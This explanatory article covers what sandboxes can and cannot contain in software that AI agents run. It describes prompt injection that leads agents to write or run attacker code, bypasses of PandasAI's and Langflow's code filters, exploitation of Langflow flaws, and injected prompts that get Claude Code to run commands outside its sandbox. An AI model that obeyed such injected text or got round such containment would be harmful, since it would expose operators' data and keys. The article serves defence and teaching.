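# What Sandboxing Can and Cannot Do About Exploitable Bugs in Software That AI Agents Run

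## Sandboxes, logic bugs and remote code execution explained

A sandbox restricts which files, network addresses and operating-system functions a program can use. Operators put one around software they do not fully trust so that, if the program misbehaves, the damage stays within the resources they gave it. This effect is usually called containment. Interest in sandboxes has grown again because of AI agents, which are language models connected to tools for running commands, calling services and changing files. An agent runs a lot of ordinary software during a job and writes some of it itself.

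A sandbox does not remove the bugs in a program. It limits the program's access to the disk, the other programs on the machine, and the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Attacks on the program usually arrive in its input, such as a web request or an uploaded file, which the operator has to let in for the program to be useful. The project behind gVisor, an open-source sandbox, gives the example of a website written in PHP. If an attacker exploits a bug in the PHP code, the sandbox helps keep the attacker off the host machine, but the attacker can still access everything that the sandbox's configuration lets the website access.

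### An invoice service for 200 firms

Suppose a small company asks an agent to build an invoice service and then to keep it running. The service has 200 customer firms. Their staff log in over the web, look up invoices, upload scanned bills and design their own invoice layouts. The agent writes the code, starts the service inside a sandbox and repairs it when something breaks. The service holds three secrets:

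- a database password, which opens the records of all 200 firms
- an API key for a model provider, which lets the service pay a language model to read the scanned bills
- a token for the code repository, which the agent left in the service's settings so that it could publish its own fixes

The sandbox lets the service read its own directory, accept web requests, and contact the database, the model provider and the repository's host, and it blocks everything else. A careful engineer would object to the third secret, but bundles of secrets like this are common. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, and noted that it needs API keys, the user's account credentials and local files to do its job.

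With the invoice service in hand, the basic terms are easy to state.

- An exploit takes advantage of a bug to gain privileges, reach protected data or disrupt a service, as gVisor's *Security Model* defines it. Example: a malformed scan that crashes the bill reader whenever someone uploads it.
- A logic bug is a flaw in which a program does what its code says but breaks a rule its owner intended. Example: the invoice page checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to the visitor's firm.
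- Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to make a program run code of the attacker's choice by sending it input over a network. Example: the service treats part of an uploaded layout as program code, so anyone who can design a layout can run commands as the service.
- Blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or use after taking over one component. Example: for the invoice service, it includes the records of 200 firms, the model account and the repository.
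- Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. Example: looking up an invoice takes a database connection and no repository token.

The two bugs in the list give an attacker different amounts of power. The missing ownership check lets a customer read other firms' invoices without running any foreign code. With the layout bug, an attacker can do anything the service can do. Neither bug breaks the sandbox. Escaping it requires a further exploit against the sandbox or the kernel behind it, which an attacker who wants invoices doesn't need.

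In security designs for agents, "contained" damage can still be large. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which sets out a security architecture for AI agents in healthcare, claims that gVisor contains the blast radius of malicious shell commands to the sandboxed environment. That is a fair description of the effect on the host and neighbouring containers. But the invoice service's sandbox contains a password to every customer's records, so an attacker who can run commands inside it could still reach those records.

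### What agents run, and why so much of it executes code

Pirch and colleagues follow the software developer Simon Willison in defining an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool here is an executable program with a defined set of arguments. One tool may write a file or send an e-mail, while another runs whatever shell command the model passes to it. Agents also install skills, add-ons that describe how to combine tools and can bring in third-party programs. By May 2026, marketplaces offered more than a million skills for OpenClaw-style agents.

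More conventional software surrounds the tools. Tool servers offer functions to a model over a common protocol, workflow servers run chains of steps on a schedule or in response to an event, and data loaders turn stored files into objects that a program can use. An agent may also both write and operate web applications like the invoice service. All of these are agent-run applications, meaning programs that an agent starts, operates or is built on.

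Many programs that AI agents run execute code by design. Workflow servers run the steps their users define, and other tools run shell commands. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes agents that look after clusters of servers and write throwaway scripts to diagnose faults. The security of such software depends on who is allowed to supply the code. A mistake in a login check, which might expose a page of settings in another program, can let an attacker use an intended feature for remote code execution (RCE) here.

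The model chooses which tool to call and what arguments to pass at run time, based on everything in its context, which can include text an attacker wrote. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker who cannot connect to a tool directly may still use prompt injection to get the agent to call it. Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that the attacker controls the agent completely, and asks which protections still hold.

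There are also many bugs. Pirch and colleagues counted over 100 CVEs, the public identifiers of disclosed software vulnerabilities, for OpenClaw from its release in November 2025 to May 2026. Five were critical and 41 were high-severity. The count is probably high partly because the project has more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, and such a popular project attracts many people looking for flaws.

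### Four kinds of sandbox

To open a file or use the network, a program must make a request to the kernel, and each such request is a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in how they handle these calls and in how much of the host's kernel the program can still access.

| Kind of sandbox | What it intercepts | What it shares with the host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system process restrictions (seccomp, Landlock) | System calls, by number and argument (seccomp); use of files, network ports and special privileges (Landlock) | The host's kernel, for every call that the rules permit |
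| Containers (Docker) | The program's view of processes, files and network, which the kernel keeps separate from the host's | The host's kernel, which the program calls directly |
| User-space kernels (gVisor) | Every system call; a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, answers it | The host's kernel at one remove: the second kernel makes a limited set of calls to it |
| Small virtual machines (Firecracker, Kata Containers) | The attempts of a separate guest kernel to reach hardware and devices | The physical processor, plus the host's virtualisation code and a monitor program |

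Process restrictions are the lightest of these. Seccomp lets a process filter its own system calls, and Landlock lets it give up access to files and ports. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, expects Landlock to soften the security impact of bugs in applications, and a process can never lift a restriction it has placed on itself. The Linux kernel documentation, under *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, says that filtering system calls "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for building one, and that rules about a program's logical behaviour should be handled elsewhere. Each system call a filter allows exposes a little more of the kernel, but tight filters are hard to write. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation of 2015 needed 224.

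Containers combine several kernel features into a package that is easy to ship and start. Docker, the best-known example, uses namespaces to give each container its own view of the system and control groups to cap its share of memory and processor time. It also withholds many privileges by default, so the "root" account inside a container is much weaker than root on the host. All the containers on a machine still share one kernel, so a kernel bug exposed to one container puts them all at risk (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). Podala Narasimha considers this isolation too weak for code that an agent has just generated and recommends gVisor or Kata Containers.

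The two stronger kinds of sandbox put another kernel between the program and the host's kernel. gVisor's kernel reimplements Linux in a memory-safe language, while a small virtual machine boots a real Linux kernel behind a hardware boundary. Overhead used to be the main objection to virtual machines, but it has shrunk. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud functions, starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead, according to Agache and colleagues. gVisor's overhead is often tolerable for agents too. *Caging the Agents* puts it at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection, compared with 500 to 3,000 milliseconds spent waiting for the model. But *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter process-level sandbox for agents, notes that a container or virtual machine can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds, and that gVisor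 can slow down or break some build tools.

The two are harder to rank by strength than the table might suggest. The gVisor project calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but it also warns in its *Security Model* that virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer. Much depends on the code that imitates disks and network cards for the guest, because that code runs on the host and can have bugs. Firecracker leaves most of it out. Its monitor has about 50,000 lines, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the older program it replaces.

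The sandboxes used for coding agents are mostly the lighter kinds. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveys the available products and places the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among those that rely on operating-system or language-level isolation, while hosted services such as E2B run each agent in a small virtual machine. Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users who answered Prasakis's questionnaire ran their agents in a sandbox. He recruited them from his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and a university course, and he treats the figure as anecdotal.

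Moving the invoice service from a container to a small virtual machine would make the host much harder for an attacker to reach. It would not fix the layout bug or the missing ownership check. The service would still run the same code, accept the same requests from customers and hold the same database password.

### Confinement and least privilege

The problem of running untrusted programs is much older than AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who gives private data to a service written by someone else can stop the service from passing the data to anyone but the customer. He called this the confinement problem. Lampson wrote that even when the customer has blocked all unauthorised access, the service can still do harm by not performing as advertised or by leaking the data. He set the first risk aside because he saw no general technical solution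 to it "short of program certification", which means checking the program itself. The missing ownership check is a failure to perform as advertised.

Lampson was more hopeful about leaks. He wrote that forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be sufficient to prevent them. He called this total isolation and dismissed it as "quite impractical", since even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry information out. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. He sorted the remaining routes by which data might escape into three groups. Storage channels are places the service can write and an outsider can read later, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill, into which a dishonest service could encode a few bits of the customer's data.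 Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all, such as the load that a program puts on the machine, which another program can measure.

Lampson's remedy for the last two groups was to let the customer determine what goes into them, or else to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The invoice service is harder to confine than the service he described because its legitimate channels can carry a lot of data. They include every page it returns to a browser and every request it sends to the model provider. Lampson also had in mind a service whose owner meant to cheat from the outset. The invoice service works as intended until somebody exploits it, but once an attacker can run code inside it, it is no easier to confine than a service built to cheat.

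Two years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. They offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. People discussing agents most often quote least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder thought its main merit was limiting the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, is to start from no access and permit exceptions, which is how Docker and Landlock treat privileges today. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that focusing narrowly on such mechanisms may lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole".

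Least privilege would remove the repository token from the invoice service, because no customer request needs it. The service does need some database access to show invoices, so least privilege can only narrow that access. One way to narrow it follows from gVisor's advice to run different customers' workloads in different sandboxes. The operator would run 200 copies of the service, each in its own sandbox with a database password that opens only one firm's records. Every copy would still have the ownership bug, but the bug could expose only that firm's invoices.

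## How a bug becomes code execution inside a sandbox

Suppose someone at one of the invoice service's customer firms exploits the layout bug by uploading a layout that contains commands. Four things happen.

1. The layout arrives in a web request. The sandbox admits it, because the operator configured it to admit web requests.
2. The service checks the request. It confirms that the sender has logged in and that the file is not too large, but it never checks whether the layout contains code.
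3. The service hands the layout to a function that interprets text as code.
4. The attacker's code runs with the service's authority. It has the same user account, the same settings and the same open connection to the database.

A sandbox acts when a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The service receives the web request through a few system calls, all of which the operator has approved. The check and the interpretation happen in the service's own memory and require nothing from the kernel beyond what the service normally uses. The attacker already has remote code execution by step 4, when the sandbox can first block the attacker's code from opening a file, starting another program or contacting an outside address.

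Even in step 4, the sandbox applies the rules written for the invoice service. gVisor, for example, cannot distinguish a request to read the settings file that came from a line the agent wrote from one that came from a line in the layout, since both come from the same process. The sandbox will never refuse an attacker who requests only what the service is allowed to access. Stricter rules help somewhat. An operator could forbid the service to start other programs, which would stop an attacker who relies on shell commands. But code inside a Python process can read files and send web requests without starting another program, and it can read a password already in memory without making a system call.

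### The main causes

Bugs of this type differ in which check is missing and in which function ends up treating data as code.

The simplest case is a program that runs code it receives. Python's built-in exec function, for example, runs text as code. Some products need a function like this. Langflow, an open-source web application for building AI agents, lets users assemble workflows from visual components, each of which is Python code that users can edit. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Sunkavally (2025) called this "remote code execution as a feature" for anyone with an account, and noted that Langflow by design does not sandbox this code.

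The layout bug is a case of template injection. A template engine builds pages from text with placeholders for values such as the customer's name and the amount due. Many engines also accept expressions in the placeholders, so a template can add up a column or format a date. This is safe while the developer writes the template and customers supply only the values. If customers write the template, the engine evaluates their expressions, and in a powerful engine an expression can access the rest of the programming language. Langflow had a similar bug in a much less obvious place. In August 2026, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* described a field that should hold only the name of a data type, but whose text reached a function that evaluates Python expressions.

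Unsafe deserialisation affects programs that load saved objects. Python's usual format for saving an object, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can include function calls. A program that opens a stranger's pickle file therefore follows the stranger's instructions during loading, before any check of the loaded contents. This affects data loaders and software that loads AI models, because some model formats build on pickle. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) analysed about 530 CVEs and attributed 28 of them (about 5%) to insecure deserialisation during model loading. Those 28 make up more than a quarter of the 98 flaws that the study classed as specific to language-model software. The usual remedy is a file format that can hold only data.

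Command injection arises when a program builds a shell command from pieces of text. The invoice service might convert scanned bills with a command-line tool and paste the uploaded file's name into the command. Some characters have a special meaning to the shell, so a carefully chosen file name could add a second command. The developer can avoid this by passing the name to the tool as a separate argument, without using a shell. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-93674* (2026) lists a critical flaw of roughly this kind in Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.2. The entry's title calls it code injection, but its description concerns operating-system commands, so the two categories are not always distinct in practice.

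Missing authentication is a failure of the check in step 2. It does not run code by itself, but it lets anyone use a feature meant for trusted users. Vulnerability databases often file one bug under several of these headings because each describes a different step. For example, GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) lists the second Langflow flaw below under missing authentication, code injection and the evaluation of untrusted expressions.

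### When a model writes the code

With agents, an attacker can also get code executed by prompting the model to write it. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives the example of a web application that solves mathematical problems. A user types a problem in ordinary language, a language model writes a program to solve it, and the application runs the program and returns the answer. With the right wording, an attacker can get the model to write a different program, such as one that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents.

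With this cause, the attacker's input can be plain English, whereas the other causes require input that contains code, or at least something that an interpreter will accept as code. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares this with unsafe deserialisation and finds the same structure, except that the model generates the harmful code itself. A filter on incoming requests can detect little, because the model writes the code only after the request has passed the filter. The attacker may not need to send a request at all, since prompt injection can use text in a spreadsheet or web page that the agent will read later.

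In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of security advisories on GitHub, 37% of the advisories involved this combination of prompt manipulation, weak handling of the model's output and authority to execute something. The figure describes reported flaws, so it doesn't show how often attackers use them.

Langflow had at least two flaws of this kind in 2026. One was in a component for working with CSV files. According to OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4* (2026), the component always switched on an option for "dangerous" code in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, and operators had no setting to turn it off. The option gave the model a tool for running Python, so an attacker could use prompt injection to run commands on the server.

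The other flaw was in Langflow's assistant, which writes new components on request. Langflow validated each component partly by running it on the server before the user had approved it, so the approval step could not stop harmful code from running. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution* warned that the code could open network connections, access files or leak data. GCVE's *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC* says validation should treat a model's output as untrusted text and run only checks that have no side effects.

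### Two Langflow flaws with one root cause

An earlier Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, also came from running code in order to check it. Langflow had an endpoint (a server address that accepts requests) for checking whether a component's code was valid. The server executed the function definitions in the submitted code. Python evaluates some parts of a definition immediately, even if the function is never called, so an attacker could place code in those parts. The endpoint required no login, even if the operator had turned authentication on, so anyone who could connect to a Langflow server could run code on it.

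Sunkavally's company, Horizon3, reported the flaw in February 2025, and Langflow fixed it in version 1.3.0 at the end of March by requiring a login. At the time, more than 500 Langflow servers were open to the internet. Sunkavally pointed out that the endpoint would still execute code for any logged-in user, but those users could already run code through the visual editor, so the remaining access seemed to give them no new ability. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

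The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in Langflow's public flows feature. A user can build a chatbot, mark it as public and share a link, and visitors can then use it without an account. The endpoint that builds and runs public flows therefore has to work without a login. It should load the flow that the owner saved, but if a visitor's request included a complete flow definition, the server built that flow instead. A flow definition contains the Python code of its components, so the visitor's code ran on the server.

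According to the finder's account on HackerNoon, Langflow has a similar endpoint for logged-in users, where the field lets them test changes to a flow before saving them. The public endpoint accepted the same field and passed it to the same code because nobody had removed it. An attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, but shared chatbot links reveal these identifiers. The attacker's code ran while the server was still assembling the flow, so the flow didn't have to work.

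Both flaws arose because text from a stranger could reach Python's exec function, which ran it with the full privileges of the server process. The 2025 fix required a login on one route to that function but left the function itself unchanged, and the developers did not check for other routes. Requiring a login could not have worked for the second flaw, because it would have broken public flows. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), which reproduces the text of the GitHub advisory, recommends removing the optional field so that public flows run only what their owners have stored.

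The finder discovered the second flaw by studying the first fix and looking for the same pattern elsewhere in the code. Attackers can do the same, so publishing a patch that closes only one route can help them find others.

### What attackers did in the first day

The security company Sysdig recorded what happened next in unusual detail using honeypots, which were deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers it set up across several cloud providers only to attract attackers. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives the following times, all in UTC.

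| Time | Event | Time since the advisory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 March 2026, 20:05 | GitHub publishes the advisory in its database | |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First attempt to exploit the flaw | 19 hours 59 minutes |
| 18 March, 16:39 | Sustained scanning of several honeypots begins | 20 hours 34 minutes |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker begins to copy out the server's environment variables | 24 hours 50 minutes |

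Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and operators often use them to supply passwords and keys. Nobody had published a working exploit on GitHub when the attacks began. Sysdig concluded that the attackers had built theirs from the advisory, which named the endpoint and explained the mechanism.

The first group of requests only tested for the flaw. Four internet addresses sent the same short piece of code, which looked up the user account the server was running under and sent the result to an outside machine. Sysdig thinks a single operator was probably behind all four. A second group of requests came from custom scripts. One attacker listed directories, looked for files with credentials and tried to download another program from a server set up in advance. Another copied out the environment variables, searched for databases and configuration files, and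 read the application's secrets from them.

One of these attackers checked which account they had and found it was user 1000, named "langflow", an ordinary account without administrator rights. That was enough access, because the Langflow process has to be able to read its own keys to use them. A sandbox that kept this process away from the host's files and kernel would still have left those keys within the attacker's reach. Rules about outgoing connections could have blocked the download and the transfer of the stolen data, at least for the addresses these attackers used.

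The honeypots are better evidence of what attackers do than of how many there are. Sysdig recorded only six source addresses in 48 hours. Two of the addresses running custom scripts sent data to the same server, so two or three operators may account for all the recorded activity. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that Sysdig's Michael Clark was confident the operators were not security researchers, mainly because they tried to download further programs. That seems right for the later stages, but first scans by researchers would look much the same as those by attackers.

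The 20-hour figure also depends on the starting date. According to the finder, Langflow merged its fix into the public code on 10 March and published an advisory in its own repository on 16 March, a day before GitHub's database entry. Attackers who were watching the project therefore had more than 20 hours to prepare. Sysdig deployed its honeypots only after the advisory, so it could not have seen any earlier attacks. These caveats do little to help defenders, because the median organisation takes about 20 days to install a patch, according to Sysdig.

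### Which version contains the fix

Operators who wanted to update quickly also faced conflicting public information about which version was safe. The maintainers' GitHub advisory correctly gives 1.9.0 as the first patched version for CVE-2026-33017. But GitHub's separate database, as preserved in OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), at first listed 1.8.1 as the last affected version and gave no patched version. The release notes for 1.8.2 then announced a fix, and other databases repeated this.

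In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) looked for the fix in the code of Langflow 1.8.2 and couldn't find it. They then ran the public exploit against that version, and it worked both on the ordinary Python package and in Langflow's official Docker image. The Docker result illustrates the four steps above, because the container did not stop the attacker's code from running.

The maintainers confirmed the mistake and quickly corrected the affected versions in GitHub's database. But 1.9.0 was still unreleased when Engelberg and Ouzan published their findings on 26 March, so they advised users to switch to a nightly development build, which blocked the exploit. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates the release of 1.9.0 to 14 April. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017*, CISA had added the flaw to its list on 25 March with a deadline of 8 April, six days before there was an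 official fixed release. CISA's instructions covered this case by telling organisations without a mitigation to stop using the product. GitLab's entry had the opposite error and still offered "no solution" in mid-May, about a month after 1.9.0 came out.

Version 1.9.0 was also vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) reports that the same public endpoint accepted visitors' code in every version before 1.9.2. Later that year, IBM published a series of bulletins about other ways to execute code. IBM's *Unauthenticated Server-Side RCE via PythonCodeStructuredTool in Public Flows* (2026) rates one of them 10, the maximum severity score. IBM's *Remote Code Execution via Code Validation Endpoint* (2026) again covers the endpoint from 2025, which had kept executing code for logged-in users for more than a year.

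| Langflow version | What the version fixed | Who could have used the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3.0 | The validation endpoint required no login | Anyone who could connect |
| 1.9.0 | Public flows accepted visitors' code (CVE-2026-33017) | Anyone with the identifier of a public flow |
| 1.9.2 | Public flows accepted visitors' code (CVE-2026-48519) | Anyone with the identifier of a public flow |
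| 1.10.0 | A tool component ran its code while the server built a public flow | Any visitor, once a user had published a flow with this component |
| 1.10.1 | The validation endpoint still executed code | Any logged-in user |
| 1.11.0 | The assistant ran model-written components before approval | A logged-in user |
| 1.11.2 | A public interface for other agents skipped the check that the other public routes used | Anyone, if the operator had enabled the interface and published an agent without a login |

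As of version 1.10.1, Langflow's validation endpoint compiles submitted code, which is enough to find syntax errors, but no longer executes it. This removes step 3 from the endpoint, whereas the login requirement added in 2025 only narrowed step 2. The visual editor can't be fixed this way because its purpose is to run users' code.

By late August 2026, CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities contained six Langflow flaws, according to CrowdSec. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw that required no login, CVE-2026-0768. Langflow may be an extreme case because it is very popular and has received unusual scrutiny. Still, the sequence suggests that a program that executes code in many places will be hard to secure by adding one check at a time.

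### PandasAI and the limits of filtering code

If an application has to run code from a model, its developers might try to inspect the code first and reject anything dangerous. For example, PandasAI is an open-source Python library that lets people ask questions about their data in ordinary language, such as which five countries had the highest sales. A language model turns the question into Python or SQL, and the library runs that code. Its developers restricted which modules the code could import, kept lists of what was allowed and added protections against manipulative prompts.

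NVIDIA's AI red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, came across the library while reviewing an internal analytics tool. The team got past all of these protections and ran code of their choice through the chat prompt. The CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) records the flaw as CVE-2024-12366 and lists versions up to 2.4.3 as vulnerable.

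The filter failed for reasons that would apply to most filters of this kind. It examined a program's text before the program ran, but much of what a Python program does is determined only at runtime. The same operation can also be written in many ways, and a filter has to recognise all of them. The list of permitted libraries had a gap as well. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* reports that libraries on the list had imported others that were not on it, and that generated code could use those indirectly. A useful data library imports a lot of other software, so a list that closed this gap completely might leave the model little to work with.

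The model did not work as a filter. A question to PandasAI is supposed to be data, and the program that answers it is code, but a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. The CERT Coordination Center attributes the flaw to the difficulty of separating instructions from data and to the library's implicit trust in whatever the model wrote.

An outside researcher publicly raised a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and in July the maintainers released mitigations for the examples they had received. In November NVIDIA sent them an updated demonstration showing ways to bypass the new version. The maintainers then added security settings and an "advanced security agent", which asks a language model whether the code is safe. NVIDIA considers this a useful extra layer that attackers can still bypass.

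Langflow's checks on code could be bypassed too. In the August 2026 bulletin about the assistant, IBM also reported a way around Langflow's scanner for dangerous code. A stricter option allowed only components whose code matched a trusted template, which in principle is much stronger than scanning. But Langflow compared only part of each template's digital fingerprint, so an attacker could craft different code with the same partial fingerprint. IBM's *Policies Component Dynamic CodeInput Fields Bypass Custom Component Validation* describes another check, which examined a component's main code field but not other fields that also held code.

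PandasAI's maintainers eventually released an extension that runs the generated code in a container, separate from the application. An attacker can still get the model to write hostile code, and the code still runs, but it has less authority in step 4. Without the extension, it runs inside the application's process, with access to the application's memory, files and keys. In the container, it has access only to what the developer puts there. If each session gets its own container, one user's attack doesn't affect another user's session.

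NVIDIA calls this kind of isolation the "only reliable boundary" for generated code. It makes a strong case against relying on filters, having broken them repeatedly. Its case for the container rests on the design, and it describes no attempt to attack the sandboxed version. The benefit also depends on how developers use the container, which is optional and has to receive the data that the question is about. Developers who copy the application's keys into it for convenience get much less protection.

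Where the sandbox is placed therefore matters as much as how strong it is. If one sandbox surrounds the whole invoice service, the attacker's code and the database password are both inside it. The operator could add a second, smaller sandbox that receives only a layout and the figures for one invoice, and returns a finished page. A hostile layout would still run its code there, but that code would have no access to the password or other firms' invoices. The service would have to treat the finished page as untrusted, since the attacker's code may have written it.

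## Logic bugs that a sandbox cannot recognise

A second sandbox for layouts would not help with the invoice service's other bug, the missing ownership check. A bookkeeper at firm A can log in with her own password and request an invoice that belongs to firm B, and the service will show it to her.

The service checks who a visitor is (authentication) but not whether she may do what she has asked (authorisation). The faulty code looks up an invoice by its number alone. Correct code would need about one more line to check that the invoice also belongs to the visitor's firm. It would take the firm from the login record, because a visitor can alter anything in the request itself.

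### Two requests that look the same

Suppose invoice 5120 belongs to firm A and invoice 5121 to firm B. A sandbox around the service can observe the following when the bookkeeper opens each one.

| Event | She opens 5120 (lawful) | She opens 5121 (unlawful) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request arrives | Read from a connection on the web port | Read from a connection on the web port |
| The service queries the database | Write to the open connection to the database's address | Write to the open connection to the database's address |
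| The database answers | Read of about 2 kilobytes | Read of about 2 kilobytes |
| The service logs the visit | One line added to a file in its own directory | One line added to a file in its own directory |
| The page goes out | Write to the web connection | Write to the web connection |
| The sandbox's decision | Allow every call | Allow every call |

The two records match. The page for 5121 may differ slightly in length, but the pages for two of firm A's invoices may too.

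One request contains the number 5120 and the other 5121. A seccomp filter can't read these numbers, because it examines only the values passed directly with a system call and not the memory those values point to. gVisor's kernel does handle the bytes, so in principle somebody could extend it to look for invoice numbers, but the number alone would not show whether to allow the request. Firm A is not allowed to open invoice 5121 because a row in the database assigns that invoice to firm B, and because the service's owner decided that firms may not read each other's invoices. The sandbox's configuration contains neither fact, because it covers only files, network addresses and system calls.

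A sandbox also cannot recognise when a service breaks rules about roles, amounts or the order of steps. The owner may want only managers to approve bills, no discount to exceed 20%, and no payment to go out before approval. A service that breaks any of these rules makes much the same system calls as one that follows them.

An operator can sometimes translate a business rule into terms that a sandbox can enforce. To keep firms from accessing each other's records, for example, the operator can run 200 copies of the service, each with a password for only one firm's records. This works because each firm can have its own process. It would not stop a clerk from approving a bill that needs a manager's approval, since clerks and managers work on the same invoices. A limit on discounts has no obvious translation into terms a sandbox can enforce.

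The alternative is an external checkpoint that interprets the meaning of the program's requests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on, and several propose something like this. ceLLMate confines browser agents by examining web requests instead of clicks, since any change to a website has to reach the site as a request. FORGE lets operators state policies in a formal logic language. Such a checkpoint could enforce the ownership rule if somebody wrote the rule down and supplied the ownership data. But a developer who forgot the rule in the service could forget it in the policy too. Rashidi notes that none of the enforcement mechanisms in the review address mistakes by the policy's author.

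### Missing, misplaced and outdated checks

Many real programs have had missing checks. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes an old flaw in Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling home devices. Its error log could contain sensitive data, but the program served the log as a plain file, by a route that bypassed the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. The fix was to serve the log through the part of the program that checks logins.

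In other cases the program has all the checks but performs the steps in the wrong order. Compagna's example is html-sanitizer, a library that removes dangerous markup from text before a website displays it. The library removed the markup first and then converted unusual forms of characters, such as extra-wide letters and brackets, into ordinary ones, which could turn text that had passed as harmless back into working markup. Each step worked correctly on its own, and the fix was to reverse their order.

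Containment software can also have ordering bugs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example from Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that may use only the folders its user selects. Those folders can contain symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. The software must follow any links in a path before it checks whether the path lies inside a permitted folder. If it checks first, a link inside the folder can let the agent reach files outside it.

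A race between check and use occurs when the facts change after a program checks them but before it acts on them. Suppose the invoice service lets firms pay bills from a prepaid balance, and firm A has €500. Two payments of €400 arrive at almost the same time. The service checks the balance for both payments before deducting either, so it approves both and firm A spends €800. The sandbox would not recognise the bug, because it would record only two ordinary payments. The developer can prevent the overspending by locking the balance, so that the check and the deduction form one step that no other payment can interrupt.

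Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use bug. The gap between the check and the use is often a few milliseconds, but with agents it can be weeks. Anthropic points out that the operator of a hosted tool can change its behaviour after a user has approved it, so that approval may no longer apply to what the tool does. Rashidi argues that researchers who study tool protocols and researchers who study race conditions are working on the same problem, acting on an outdated check, but don't share a vocabulary for it. Permissions can also go out of date. PORTICO, one system in the review, gives an agent access for a single subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends.

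### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority to do something they aren't authorised to do themselves. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its system directory, which held its usage statistics and also the system's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions instead, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

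Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler acted for two parties and had authority from both. It used one authority to write its statistics and the other to write the user's output, but it could not tell the operating system which one it was using for a particular write. The compiler could have checked file names itself, but that repair would have been fragile because its developers would have had to anticipate every sensitive file. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and also carry the permission to use it. A user who can hand over only the capabilities they hold cannot direct the compiler to a file that is closed to them.

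The invoice service is in the same position as the compiler. Its database password covers every firm, so the database accepts a query for firm B's invoice even when the request came from firm A. In the spirit of Hardy's remedy, the service could open a restricted database session when somebody logs in, covering only that person's firm, and use it for every lookup. If a developer later forgot an ownership check, a lookup of another firm's invoice would still find nothing. This works only if the code that handles customers' requests has no other database session available.

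Agents are easily confused deputies because they hold their owner's authority and read text from strangers. Rashidi describes SEAgent, a system that treats one agent's misuse of another's privileges as a confused deputy problem and tracks how information flows between agents and tools to block it. A privileged process outside the sandbox can also be a confused deputy. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, such a process decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt, or a tired user's approval, can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. A credential broker, which adds secrets to a sandboxed program's requests, can be misused in a similar way.

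### Claude Code and the trust prompt

Claude Code has also had logic bugs. It runs on a developer's computer, and when they open a project, it prompts them to say whether they trust the folder. This matters because a project can contain Claude Code settings that define hooks, which are commands that run automatically. Developers often open projects by people they don't know, for example to review a proposed change.

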